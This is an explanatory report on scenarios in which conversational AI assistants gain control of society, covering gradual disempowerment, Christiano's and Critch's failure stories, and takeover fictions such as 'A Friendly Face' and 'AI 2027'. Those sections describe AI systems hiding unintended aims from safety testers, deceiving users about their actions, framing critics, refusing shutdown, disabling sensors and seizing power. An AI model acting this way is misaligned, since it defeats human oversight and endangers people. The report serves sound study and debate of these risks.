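# Scenarios in which conversational AI comes to run society: the arguments and the evidence

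## What a conversational assistant is, and how the idea of machine government arose

A conversational assistant is a computer program that people instruct in ordinary language and that answers, advises and increasingly acts for them. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are well-known examples. Philosophers, AI researchers and company heads discuss scenarios in which such a program makes or shapes most of the important decisions in a society. Some expect power to shift gradually to assistants without anyone planning it. Others fear that somebody, or the AI itself, will seize power through them, and a few want people to hand over power deliberately. Critics either insist that people must stay in charge however well an AI decides, or consider the scenarios improbable.

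The idea of a governing machine is more than a century old, and early writers mostly pictured a single central one. A conversational assistant talks with people individually, in private and at their own request, which gives it ways to gain power that a central machine would not have.

### How an assistant works

A conversational assistant is built on a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The developer sets the numbers by having the model predict what comes next throughout an enormous body of text and adjusting them slightly after each prediction. At this stage the model can continue any text, but it is a poor assistant because it may well follow a question with similar questions.

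A further round of training turns a language model into an assistant. People write sample answers, human raters or other models judge which of two answers is better, and the developer adjusts the model's numbers to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Much of the assistant's character comes from this round, including what it refuses to do and how it treats disputed political questions. Users usually see only the results of the choices made in this training.

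The developer can also steer the assistant without retraining it. The developer, or another company that has built a product on the model, places instructions called a "system prompt" before the user's first message. These may set a tone, forbid a topic or supply facts about the user, who normally does not see them. Whoever wrote the system prompt can change it overnight for every user at once. An answer about rent control, for example, therefore depends on the system prompt as well as the model's training and the user's wording.

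An assistant becomes an agent when software connects it to tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment service. The model writes a command, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next step, until the task is done. OpenAI launched such a product, Dots, for paying users on September 29, 2026. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) lists what the agent did for the journalist Casey Newton, who tried it early: it turned down a radio interview that clashed with his calendar, drafted an email to a lawyer about a vacation policy, answered a bookkeeper's questions, and filled in part of an insurance form after finding the lease and searching city websites. Such work requires access to messages, email and sometimes bank details, and it requires the agent to be honest about what it has done. The day before the launch, OpenAI had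 announced that it was scrapping another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done.

The newest agents, as described in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026), take on "ongoing responsibilities" and look for ways to help before the user asks. In one example, an agent notices a price drop on a television the user has already bought, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund claim once the user approves. The agent has already decided what deserves attention by the time it seeks approval.

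### How many people use assistants, and for what

The fullest study of use is *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025). They classified a representative sample of conversations with an automated system designed to protect users' privacy. They found that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, less than three years after its release. Growth was faster in lower-income countries, and an early surplus of male users had shrunk greatly.

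ChatGPT's use has grown a good deal since then. OpenAI counted 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and announced on July 31 that it had passed one billion active users, as CTV News (2026) reported. On November 2 Adam Fry, who heads its consumer products, put the weekly figure at 1.2 billion, about 200 million more than 60 days earlier. He also said that ChatGPT handles search-type queries at roughly a fifth of Google's volume, according to the Chinese finance site Jinrongjie's *OpenAI Consumer Product Head Says ChatGPT Has 1.2 Billion Weekly Users* (2026, in Chinese). ChatGPT has more than 100 million paid subscriptions, or about one for every twelve weekly users, writes Faisal (2026) in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. These are the company's own counts for one product, and they don't measure how much people rely on it, since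 a person who asks for one recipe a week counts the same as one who consults the assistant before every decision.

Most requests are mundane. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total, and that practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that guidance accounts for about 29% of use, with tutoring alone at around a tenth of all messages. Information-seeking had risen from 14% to 24%, while writing had fallen from 36% to 24%. Guidance and information together make up more than half of use, so in a typical exchange the user wants information or advice.

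The same three uses still lead in OpenAI's later report, *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (2026), although the share of messages about images and other media reached 7.8% after the company released a new image tool in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *2026Q1 update*, the balance between work and private use on consumer accounts followed earlier trends in the first quarter. The update excludes Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals generally manage for themselves. Public statistics are therefore most limited for agents that act and assistants inside institutions, both of which matter a great deal to this report.

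### Influence, delegation and handover

OpenAI sorts messages by what the user wants. Two of its categories are "asking" and "doing", where "asking" means seeking information or advice that helps the user understand or decide. The difference matters more as the stakes rise. Suppose a mayor has to close one of two branch libraries.

She begins by asking an assistant which branch to close. It compares visitor numbers, bus routes and repair costs and suggests the one on the east side. She reads the answer, argues with it, rings the head librarian and makes up her mind. The assistant has influence here, since it may have changed what she believes or chooses, but she makes the decision and has to defend it before the council. That influence can still be considerable. If the answer left out the option of keeping both branches open on shorter hours, she may never have considered it.

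The following year she lets the assistant draft the library budget, summarise residents' letters and write replies for her to sign. Later it approves applications to use library rooms, and she sees only a monthly total. All of this is delegation, because she or the council can take the work back. Schneier predicted many such tasks in his 2023 essay *Ten Ways AI Will Change Democracy*. He wrote that legislators' offices sort letters into piles for and against, whereas an AI could summarise them in detail and pick out the unusual arguments. AI could also help to write laws, or weigh evidence as an arbiter. It could even vote for a citizen after learning their preferences from what they said and did, which Schneier expected would raise turnout but distance people further from politics.

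In a handover, the council might amend the city's charter so that the assistant sets the budget and the development plan from then on, and no official can overrule it. A nation that did the same with its laws and economy would have given an AI lasting authority over the direction of society. A mayor who lets a program decide on applications for meeting rooms has not given it that kind of authority, even if no human reviews the applications.

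Delegation is easy to distinguish from handover in principle, but harder in practice. Whether power has moved depends on both the legal right to take a task back and the practical ability to do so, and the ability can disappear while the right remains. A mayor who signs three hundred drafts a week without reading them still has the right to refuse, but she can hardly exercise it. If she has dismissed the staff who once wrote the budget, she may be unable to take that task back at all. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described something close to this for companies in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). He wanted OpenAI to be the first big company with an AI as chief executive, in charge of "the whole thing" rather than one department. He imagined that he might stay on for public appearances while the AI worked out what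 to do. An outsider could learn little from job titles about who makes the decisions in such a company.

### The governing machine before computers could talk

E. M. Forster described the loss of practical ability in his 1909 story "The Machine Stops". People live underground, each alone in a small room, and press buttons to get food, music, medicine and conversation with distant friends from the Machine. They dislike travel and avoid touching one another. A committee exists, but nobody understands the whole Machine any more. When the music falters and the air goes foul, people complain and then get used to it, and when the Machine stops, they die. Nobody in the story seizes power, and the Machine isn't trying to control anyone. Forster contributed the idea that comfort alone can make people totally dependent, and that they may lose the skills needed for repair before anyone notices.

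The first serious discussion of a machine that would govern appeared in *Le Monde* on December 28, 1948. Its author, Dominique Dubarle, was a Dominican friar and theologian with an interest in logic. He was reviewing *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines that the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had published only two months earlier. Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner*, a history of the article, that hardly any true computers existed at the time, and none in France. Yet Dubarle understood that the new machines would do more than arithmetic, because they could gather and process information to produce decisions as well as knowledge.

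His argument, which the French activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted in *Règne machinal* (2021), starts from the statistical regularities in economic life and public opinion. Because of these, a machine could collect data on production and markets, combine them with the average psychology of the population, and compute what would probably happen next. It could not predict human affairs with certainty, but anti-aircraft predictors already worked with probabilities, and chess machines showed that a device could also look for the best move. Government resembles a game in the sense used by John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory, but with incomplete rules and many players. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every part of the game and the only one to co-ordinate all the parts. It could then make everyone else choose between near-immediate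 ruin and co-operation with the plan, without needing violence.

Dubarle doubted that this would come soon. The rules of the human game change as the players react to its results, and he pointed to the Gallup organisation's failure to predict Harry Truman's victory in the American election that autumn. He thought the forecasts could become stable under only two conditions. Either most players are ignorant enough for skilled players to exploit, or people have enough good will to leave their decisions to one or a few privileged leaders. Deception and consent are still the two main ways writers imagine an AI, or its owners, deliberately gaining power. Dubarle liked neither condition, and he feared a world state that secured the "statistical happiness of the masses" through deliberate injustice.

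Wiener replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), where he quoted the passage at length. He feared that one person or a small group would use the machine to increase their control over everybody else, or that politicians would govern by techniques as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them. He thought the machine was far too crude to take control by itself, and that its great weakness was that it could not yet take in the enormous variety of human situations. He warned separately about any machine built to make decisions. A machine that cannot learn will carry out its instructions literally, like the charm in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", which grants a father's wish for money through compensation for his son's death, while one that can learn will not necessarily make the decisions people would have made, or ones they would accept.

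The reassuring part of Wiener's answer has aged badly. Current assistants cope with a vast range of human situations, and they are learning machines, the type his second warning was about. The other part, his worry about the machines' owners, still holds. Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the French school for senior civil servants, took a similar line in a 1980 *Le Monde* article that Pièces et main d'œuvre also reprinted. He wrote that governing machines make their holders more effective but no wiser. At the time, the average French citizen already appeared in some two hundred files.

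Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) leaves out the human owners. Four great Machines, one for each region, plan the world economy, though formally they only give advice. Small faults appear, such as a surplus of steel and a canal behind schedule. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are causing these minor losses deliberately, to ease members of an anti-Machine society out of positions of influence. They do so because they extend the rule against harming a human being to humanity as a whole. People can still refuse the Machines' advice, but this makes no difference, because the Machines expect some managers to disobey and allow for it in their calculations. In the terms of the mayor's example, the Machines' influence has become rule without anyone handing power to them.

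In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, machines run society openly and nearly everyone likes the arrangement. Artificial Minds run the starships and the vast artificial worlds on which people live. There is no money and no want, and people do much as they please, while the Minds handle almost everything of consequence. Several heads of AI companies cite the Culture as a good future. Elon Musk named SpaceX's landing platforms after its ships, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic turned to one of the novels at the end of his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Banks's people have lost control and still live freely and well, which neither Forster nor Dubarle had thought possible. But as a novelist, Banks could simply make his Minds benevolent. Present views differ on whether anyone could build such minds and know that they had.

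| View | What its holders expect or want | Factual questions on which it turns |
|---|---|---|
| Power drifts to assistants | People and institutions pass on one task after another until they cannot take them back | Do people follow assistants' advice? Do they lose the ability to manage without it? |
| Power is seized through assistants | A misaligned AI, or the few people who control one, exploits the trust of its users | How far can an assistant change beliefs? Can outsiders detect hidden aims or instructions? |
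| People should hand power over | An aligned AI would govern better than people do | Does AI decide better on public questions? Can anyone verify that it is aligned? |
| People should keep power | Good decisions do not by themselves give a right to rule | Can human control remain real once institutions depend on AI, and what does it cost? |
| The scenarios are unlikely or badly framed | Institutions adapt slowly, and talk of AI rule distracts from nearer problems | What have governments actually handed over? Do effects found in experiments hold in ordinary life? |

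## The view that control passes to assistants gradually, with no one deciding it

At a Federal Reserve conference on July 22, 2025, an audience member asked Sam Altman what kept him up at night. He described three "scary categories", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). In the first, an enemy obtains superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, before anyone else can defend against it. In the second, an AI refuses to let people switch it off. In the third, which Altman found harder to imagine but "quite scary", the models "kind of accidentally take over the world". People come to rely on systems they can't understand, and society can "veer in a sort of strange direction", even though nobody bears any malice and the AI never turns against its makers.

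Altman explained the idea with chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a person who chose among a computer's suggested moves could play better than the computer alone. Then the programs improved until the person only made the team worse. Altman said the period when people helped lasted two or three months. That is far too short, since mixed teams were still winning tournaments eight years after Kasparov's defeat, but he has the order of events right. He then imagined a similar situation in government, where "the President of the United States cannot do better than following ChatGPT-7's recommendation" and can't really understand it either. He also imagined that he could run OpenAI no better than ChatGPT-7 could, and put it in charge. "That might be the right decision in any individual case," he said, but together such decisions would transfer a significant part of society's decision-making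 to a system that people don't fully understand.

On this view, control can pass to assistants even if their advice is good and each person who follows it is acting sensibly. Altman saw an early case in young people who say they can't make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything, and who will do whatever it recommends. He was troubled by this, and would be even if ChatGPT gave better advice than any human therapist. He called the habit "really common" but gave no figures, so studies of reliance are a better guide to how common it is.

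Three months later Altman gave a different version to the economist Tyler Cowen, on Conversations with Tyler. In this one, the whole world talks to one model, which keeps learning from the world and, without any intention, "subtly convinces you of something". The president in the earlier example had in effect delegated his decisions, whereas here people still make their own, but the assistant influences what they believe. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he found people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right. A professor's experience may not apply here, because he sees his students for a few months, while an assistant may talk with the same person for years. Even a tiny influence could matter if it moved a billion people in the same direction, but Altman offered no evidence that assistants have such an influence.

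In the same conversation, Altman said he wanted to put an AI in charge of OpenAI, although in July he had given that as one of his examples of how things could go wrong. A company head may fear a world in which AIs run companies and still not want to be the last to appoint one.

### Why institutions serve people, and why they might stop

Altman said little about why the drift should harm anyone if the assistants decide well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest answer. The title refers to people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why these institutions serve people tolerably well today. The first is that people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions depend on people's work, taxes,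 consent and attention, and have to offer something in return. They think the second reason may matter more, and that it is overlooked because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could manage without people.

AI researchers call a system "aligned" if it pursues the aims its makers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to institutions, so that an economy is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. An economy can therefore become misaligned even if every AI in it does what its owner asks.

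The argument is clearest for the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and payment for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. People can buy coffee because growers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and because the buyers have earned some themselves. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into other work. If AI can do almost all mental work more cheaply, it can take the new jobs as well. Wages then shrink as a share of income, and ordinary buyers lose influence over what the economy produces. Firms also let AI choose their suppliers, investments and staff, because checking every decision would make them slower than competitors that skip the checks. The law may add to the pressure to use AI, since employers must provide workers with a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions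 but have no comparable duties to AI systems.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the theory of cultural evolution to AI. Ideas and customs have always needed human minds to carry them, which limited the harm they could do, because a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens once AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas themselves. An early example in the paper is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies would then play Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines reproduced it easily. Assistants also offer unlimited patience and affection, which people can't give one another, so many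 will welcome them as companions and advisers.

Governments, too, depend on people: they need taxes from their citizens' work, and even dictators need soldiers and police, who may refuse orders. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if it lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state living on taxes from AI companies would become similarly indifferent to its citizens, and that automated surveillance and policing would give it less reason to fear protest.

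The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. Norway became rich on oil and stayed a democracy. Retired people do no paid work in most countries, yet politicians compete hard for their votes. Votes and established institutions evidently give people some influence that doesn't depend on their economic value, at least in states that still need most of their other citizens. Nobody knows how long that influence would last in a state that needed none of its citizens.

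A healthy institution may not be able to correct a failing one, because people's loss of influence in one area can weaken their resistance in others. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes the AI companies and pays everybody an income. People have money again, but they have less political power, because the government no longer depends on their taxes and they now depend on its payments. The companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and voters who get their news through AI may be less able to organise against them. The same connections between areas can also help people regain influence, and a determined electorate could still regulate the companies. Kulveit and colleagues show that nobody should count on this happening, but they don't show that it would fail.

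"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. Under *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever while their share of control shrinks. Crime is low, public services work and elections happen on time, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. The paper compares this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which have more artists, better tools and wider audiences than before, yet little influence over the states around them. Under *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. AI businesses outbid them for land and energy, they can't understand the law without a machine's help, and the state treats them as a nuisance.

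Someone who would happily live among Banks's Minds might accept relative disempowerment. Accepting it is risky, because people in that position could do little to stop their disempowerment from becoming absolute. Kulveit and colleagues call even relative disempowerment an enormous loss, since humanity could no longer direct most of its resources toward its own goals.

The evidence in "Gradual Disempowerment" consists of historical analogies and economic reasoning, and critics doubt that the mechanisms would work as described. The paper suggests ways to check, such as tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much popular content humans still produce and how complicated new laws become. It also admits that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

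### Earlier versions by Christiano and Critch

Six years earlier, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019), tracing it to the difference between what people want and what they can measure. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Nobody can find out by trial and error whether electing Alice would help to create the society Bob wants. AI makes trial and error far more powerful but helps much less with problems that can't be solved that way. A police force might therefore lower the number of complaints by suppressing them, and advisers might convince wealthy investors that their money is changing the world when it isn't. People would notice such failures at first and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated for them to correct, and there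 might never be a point when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

The second half of his essay adds a danger that Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on. Training might produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake. These would score well, because looking useful and harmless is a good way to gain influence, and they would keep behaving well until a war, a cyberattack or some other crisis made recovery impossible. Control could also be lost quietly. For example, an automated army might one day ignore a general's order, and every attempt to respond would run into the same problem.

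Christiano's next story assumes that society handles AI quite competently. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), AI systems design factories, manage investments and plan for war, and people judge them by results because their reasoning is too hard to follow. When a financial adviser puts a client's money into a fraud, developers train the next version to avoid anything that would later be exposed as fraud. They also add cameras and audit the auditors, and for years this works. People are healthier, better educated and happier by every measure they have, though many feel they are on a train already moving too fast to jump off. They could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its own AI systems can produce good forecasts showing this.

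Christiano's story also describes how warnings stop working. At first, watchdog systems explain real dangers and people act on the warnings. Later the dangers become so complicated that nobody can tell a true alarm from a false one. Auditing systems trained to be sceptical always report a problem but can never demonstrate it in terms a human would understand. In the end the machines disable the sensors and kill or stop anyone who interferes. Christiano meant the story to explore one possibility. He assumed that alignment was harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

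Of these scenarios, Andrew Critch's begins with the product most like today's assistants. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) imagines "management assistant" software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff for them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, forming what Critch calls a "production web". They sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so courts looking for harm to consumers find no case against them. By the time people understand that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't.

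Critch told three versions of the story. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another. In the third, the banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. All three versions end the same way, because when one company or government declines to play a role, competition pushes someone else into it. He compared this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a window, the others keep going and that person hurries to catch up. Aligning or shutting down a single AI or company would therefore not be enough, and people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

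Critch wrote all three versions on the assumption that competition overcomes every obstacle, so their identical endings are limited evidence that it would. He does think the danger is real. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of a further 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. The estimate is a personal judgement, and nobody has derived such a number from data.

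### A ministry adopts an assistant

An imaginary ministry of agriculture illustrates how the steps might follow one another. Its sixty analysts work out how a change in subsidies would affect farms, food prices and rivers, and draft the minister's letters and regulations.

In the first year, the ministry buys an assistant for drafting. Its analysts know the subject better than the assistant does, and they correct its drafts. If the ministry cancels the contract, letters will take longer to write and little else will change.

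By the third year the minister is asking the assistant for advice, and it compares four possible subsidy schemes for her overnight. Its forecasts of farm incomes are better than her analysts', so she has good reason to follow it, like the president in Altman's example. The analysts still review its recommendations, but they overrule it less and less because they are usually wrong when they do. The ministry could still go back to making decisions without the assistant, since it has sixty people who can do the work, but the decisions would be somewhat worse.

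In the fourth year, the finance ministry asks why the government is paying sixty people who just agree with the assistant, and the agriculture ministry stops hiring junior analysts. The officials who make this decision see it as a budget matter, but it makes going back to human analysts harder. If it takes ten years to train a senior analyst, mostly through the routine work that the assistant now does, then every year without recruits makes the gap harder to fill. Nobody notices because the experienced analysts still work there. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of decision "anticipatory disinvestment". Employers stop developing a human skill, and people stop acquiring it, because both expect machines to take over the work, and their expectation helps bring that about.

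Ten years later a dozen analysts remain, and most of their experience is in supervising the assistant. They can no longer tell whether a briefing is right, only whether it is clear. The ministry judges the assistant by things it can count, such as farm incomes, complaints and prompt payments. These measures leave out the fertility of the soil in thirty years, which is the problem Christiano described. Farmers' unions now use assistants to write thousand-page submissions that only another assistant can read in time, and the courts and the payments office have adapted their procedures to the ministry's output. The minister still has the legal right to reject any recommendation. But while the ministry alone could have gone back to its old way of working in the third year, the unions, the courts and the payments office would now have to go back with it.

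In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said he thought the most likely dangers would arise in a world like this, where very few humans understand the most important domains. If an AI did have its own aims, it would have little need to outwit anyone in such a world.

But the ministry's decline was avoidable. No rival ministry of agriculture can put it out of business, and the pressure on it came from the finance ministry and from a minister who wanted good results. It could have kept fifteen analysts to make forecasts every year without the assistant, and compared their forecasts with the assistant's. That would have cost fifteen salaries. A defence ministry that has to react to an attack within seconds, or a trading firm whose competitors act in milliseconds, has no such easy alternative. The agriculture ministry would find it hard to defend the fifteen salaries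 after a decade in which the assistant's forecasts had been better every time.

### Would aligned assistants warn people in time?

If the ministry's assistant had been aligned with the minister, it might have told her in the fourth year what the hiring freeze would lead to. The researcher Carl Shulman raised a general form of this objection in the discussion under *What failure looks like*. He wrote that people who had fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and that together they would largely reverse harms such as the manipulation of social media users for clicks. He thought the intermediate scenarios were unstable, so people would either regain control or lose almost all of it. In the same exchange, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

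A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an article by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, read Kulveit and colleagues as claiming that people would lose power even if everyone had an AI representative that was loyal to them, open to correction and in control of their assets. The commenter disagreed with that claim. Kulveit and colleagues do say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, but they also list AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests among the ideas worth developing.

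They reply that a warning helps only people who are able to act on it, and competition can prevent that. An honest assistant may tell a company director that full automation will leave her board with nothing to decide, but it may also have to tell her that a competitor will take her customers if she waits. At the Federal Reserve, Altman recalled a customer who had accepted that AI needed new controls but feared that without AI "we don't continue to exist as a business". Altman sells AI and was recalling someone else's remark, so the anecdote can't show how strong the pressure is, but it does show that some managers already reason this way.

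The ministry's assistant follows the ministry's instructions, and being aligned with the minister doesn't oblige it to warn farmers or voters that their influence is shrinking. Some ministers might welcome needing fewer officials who could object.

How far the reply succeeds depends on whether competition takes control away from owners or only from people who slow decisions down. A firm in which a person approves each purchase will lose to one in which an AI buys within seconds. But the shareholders of the faster firm can let an AI run everything and still decide who runs it and how to spend the profits. They have strong selfish reasons to keep that right, and aligned assistants would help them keep it, whereas Christiano's investors lost theirs to advisers who deceived them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution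 began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that ownership does not guarantee power in a fast-growing economy, though the aristocrats lost theirs to other humans.

It also matters whether staying in control delays growth once or slows it every year. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and the careless one grows by 10% a year. If the careful one gives up a single year of growth to make its AI safe and then grows just as fast, the careless economy will always be 10% larger, a gap the careful country can tolerate. If the careful one must check every new generation of AI and so grows by only 9% a year, the careless economy will be 58% larger after fifty years, and the gap will keep widening. Critch's story and Christiano's 2021 story both depend on something like the second case. Nobody yet knows which case is more realistic. If the two countries agreed to make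 the same checks, the careful one would not fall behind in either case, and honest assistants might help them negotiate the agreement.

If alignment works, then, competition seems more likely to leave a few owners in charge than to leave nobody in charge. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* reached a similar conclusion, calling concentration of power a more robust worry than the complete disempowerment of humanity and asking for further work on it. For most people the difference would be small, because those who live on their wages would lose their bargaining power either way. An assistant's warning would help them only while employers and governments still needed them. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that at some point people would no longer be able to reverse the changes, because they would have no other way to run things and nearly all of the "people" doing anything in the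 world, meaning the AI systems, would not want them reversed.

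## The view that power is seized through a trusted assistant, by the AI or by its owners

Other writers describe scenarios in which somebody does set out to take power, unlike in the imaginary ministry of agriculture. An assistant gains people's trust, and access to their affairs, by being useful. That position then serves an aim its users don't know about. The aim may be the AI's own, picked up by accident during training, or it may belong to the few people who control the AI.

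Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that the two versions have much in common. Both begin with people building AI of superhuman ability. The AI then takes power, either for itself if it is misaligned and seeks power, or for a small group if that group controls it. A user might see much the same thing either way, a helpful assistant that is nearly always right. But progress in alignment affects the two dangers differently. An AI that reliably does what its controllers intend won't seize power for itself, but it is also what someone planning a coup would need.

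### "A Friendly Face"

"A Friendly Face" (2023), which Karl von Wendt and colleagues wrote at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tells a story in which the AI itself seizes power. The story is set in 2026 and is meant as an example of how AI could escape control, not as a prediction. A company called MegaAI builds Friendlyface, an assistant that writes messages, books flights and advises people on their careers, taxes and marriages. It asks the user to confirm before it acts, and it can write programs but may not run them. In training, three other AIs judge each of its decisions. One estimates whether a court would find it lawful, another whether a doctor or psychologist would find it healthy, and the third whether the user would be glad of it in hindsight. Testers love Friendlyface. The developers worry about dependence, so they train it to encourage people to rely on it less.

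The company's safety team finds nothing wrong with Friendlyface but still won't call it safe, because the assistant can tell that it is being tested. If it had an aim its developers disliked, it would have good reason to hide that aim until after release, because they would otherwise retrain it or cancel the launch. Good behaviour in tests therefore looks the same whether the model is aligned or hiding such an aim, which researchers call "deceptive alignment". The team asks for more time to rule this out. But a competitor is about to launch, so the managers give the team four weeks to prove that Friendlyface *is* deceiving them, and release it when no proof appears.

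Friendlyface becomes a huge success, and odd things happen around it, each with an innocent explanation. Competitors lose data, and their best staff leave for MegaAI. A magazine obtains conversation records that partly support the suspicion that the assistant is responsible, but another report accuses one of the reporters of taking a competitor's money, and doubts remain. The new head of the safety team warns two executives about deception, and the company fires him the next day because documents have surfaced that seem to show him plotting with competitors.

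By this time MegaAI's managers also depend on Friendlyface. At a retreat with no electronic devices, the finance chief admits that she approves its emails every morning, sometimes without knowing who they are for or why they are needed, and that things always work out. The chief executive tells her that any clerk could do her job with Friendlyface's help. A year after the launch, the board takes "suggestions" that read like orders, and nobody in the company can explain why automated factories and data centres are being built. Officials would like to regulate MegaAI, but they value the weapons and intelligence it provides. Most opponents give up after a hint that resistance is hopeless. Others lose their jobs, go to prison or die in staged accidents. The story ends before Friendlyface reveals its aim, though von Wendt and colleagues believe that such a future would lead to human extinction.

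The finance chief follows the rule that a person must approve each action, but the rule protects nobody because she can no longer judge what she approves. She is like the mayor who signs three hundred drafts a week, except that what the finance chief approves now furthers somebody else's plan.

Von Wendt and colleagues explicitly assume that current types of language model can reach human-level general intelligence by growing larger, that neither hardware nor data prevents this, that governments don't regulate the technology effectively beforehand, and that companies keep competing without a pause. The plot also requires training to give Friendlyface a lasting aim that nobody intended, and Friendlyface to hide that aim from people who are looking for it. In *The Problem*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduction to the danger, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) consider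 it very likely that a superintelligence would pursue the wrong goals. The usual reasoning is that a system can complete long tasks only if it keeps adjusting its actions until it gets a result, which is roughly what pursuing a goal means, and that training rewards the result without checking why the system produced it. This makes unintended aims plausible, but it doesn't show that they would extend over years and include control of a company, since a model might equally end up with aims limited to its current task.

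The story also leaves out any honest AI as capable as Friendlyface. Its one named competitor, Helpinghand, is so clumsy that people laugh at it. If the magazine and the courts could have consulted a comparable assistant that didn't share Friendlyface's aim, they might have traced the hacking to its source. In the real 2026, they probably could have consulted one. Cotra (2026) writes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another in the most important abilities. Such competition helps only if the other assistants are willing to expose a dishonest one, and Cotra doubts they would be, because developers train them all in broadly similar ways.

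### The government's adviser in "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and an early reader of "A Friendly Face", commented that a takeover by persuasion was much more likely than most people thought, but that the story neglected hacking and the AI's part in improving itself. Both have a large role in "AI 2027", the scenario he published with Scott Alexander and three others in April 2025.

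In this scenario a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its own models to do AI research. One of them, Agent-4, outperforms every human researcher and has acquired aims that its makers didn't intend. Staff find signs that it has been misleading them, especially about research that might reveal those aims. A committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to stop using it, with a Chinese competitor only about two months behind. In the "race" ending, one of two, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company.

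Optimists hope that AI will align its successors in this way, but with good aims. A commenter on "A Friendly Face" illustrated the idea with invented numbers. Suppose each generation is 50% more capable than the last, and its aims drift by 0.1%. After 32 generations, AI would be more than 400,000 times as capable, but its aims would have changed by only about 3%. If the first generation had bad aims, the same process would preserve them equally well.

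OpenBrain first gives Agent-5 to its own leaders and to selected officials. They find it entertaining and more useful than any colleague they have ever had, and a gap opens between the officials who get its advice and those who don't. Its record is so good that people in government believe what it tells them about the contest with China. On its advice, the government creates special economic zones with few regulations, where robots build factories that make more robots. By then Agent-5 would be very difficult to remove. China's leading AI is also misaligned, and the two systems work out a treaty that appears to end the arms race. Together they design a new AI that is supposed to enforce the treaty for both governments but secretly serves the two systems. In 2030, when the robots no longer need human help, the new AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

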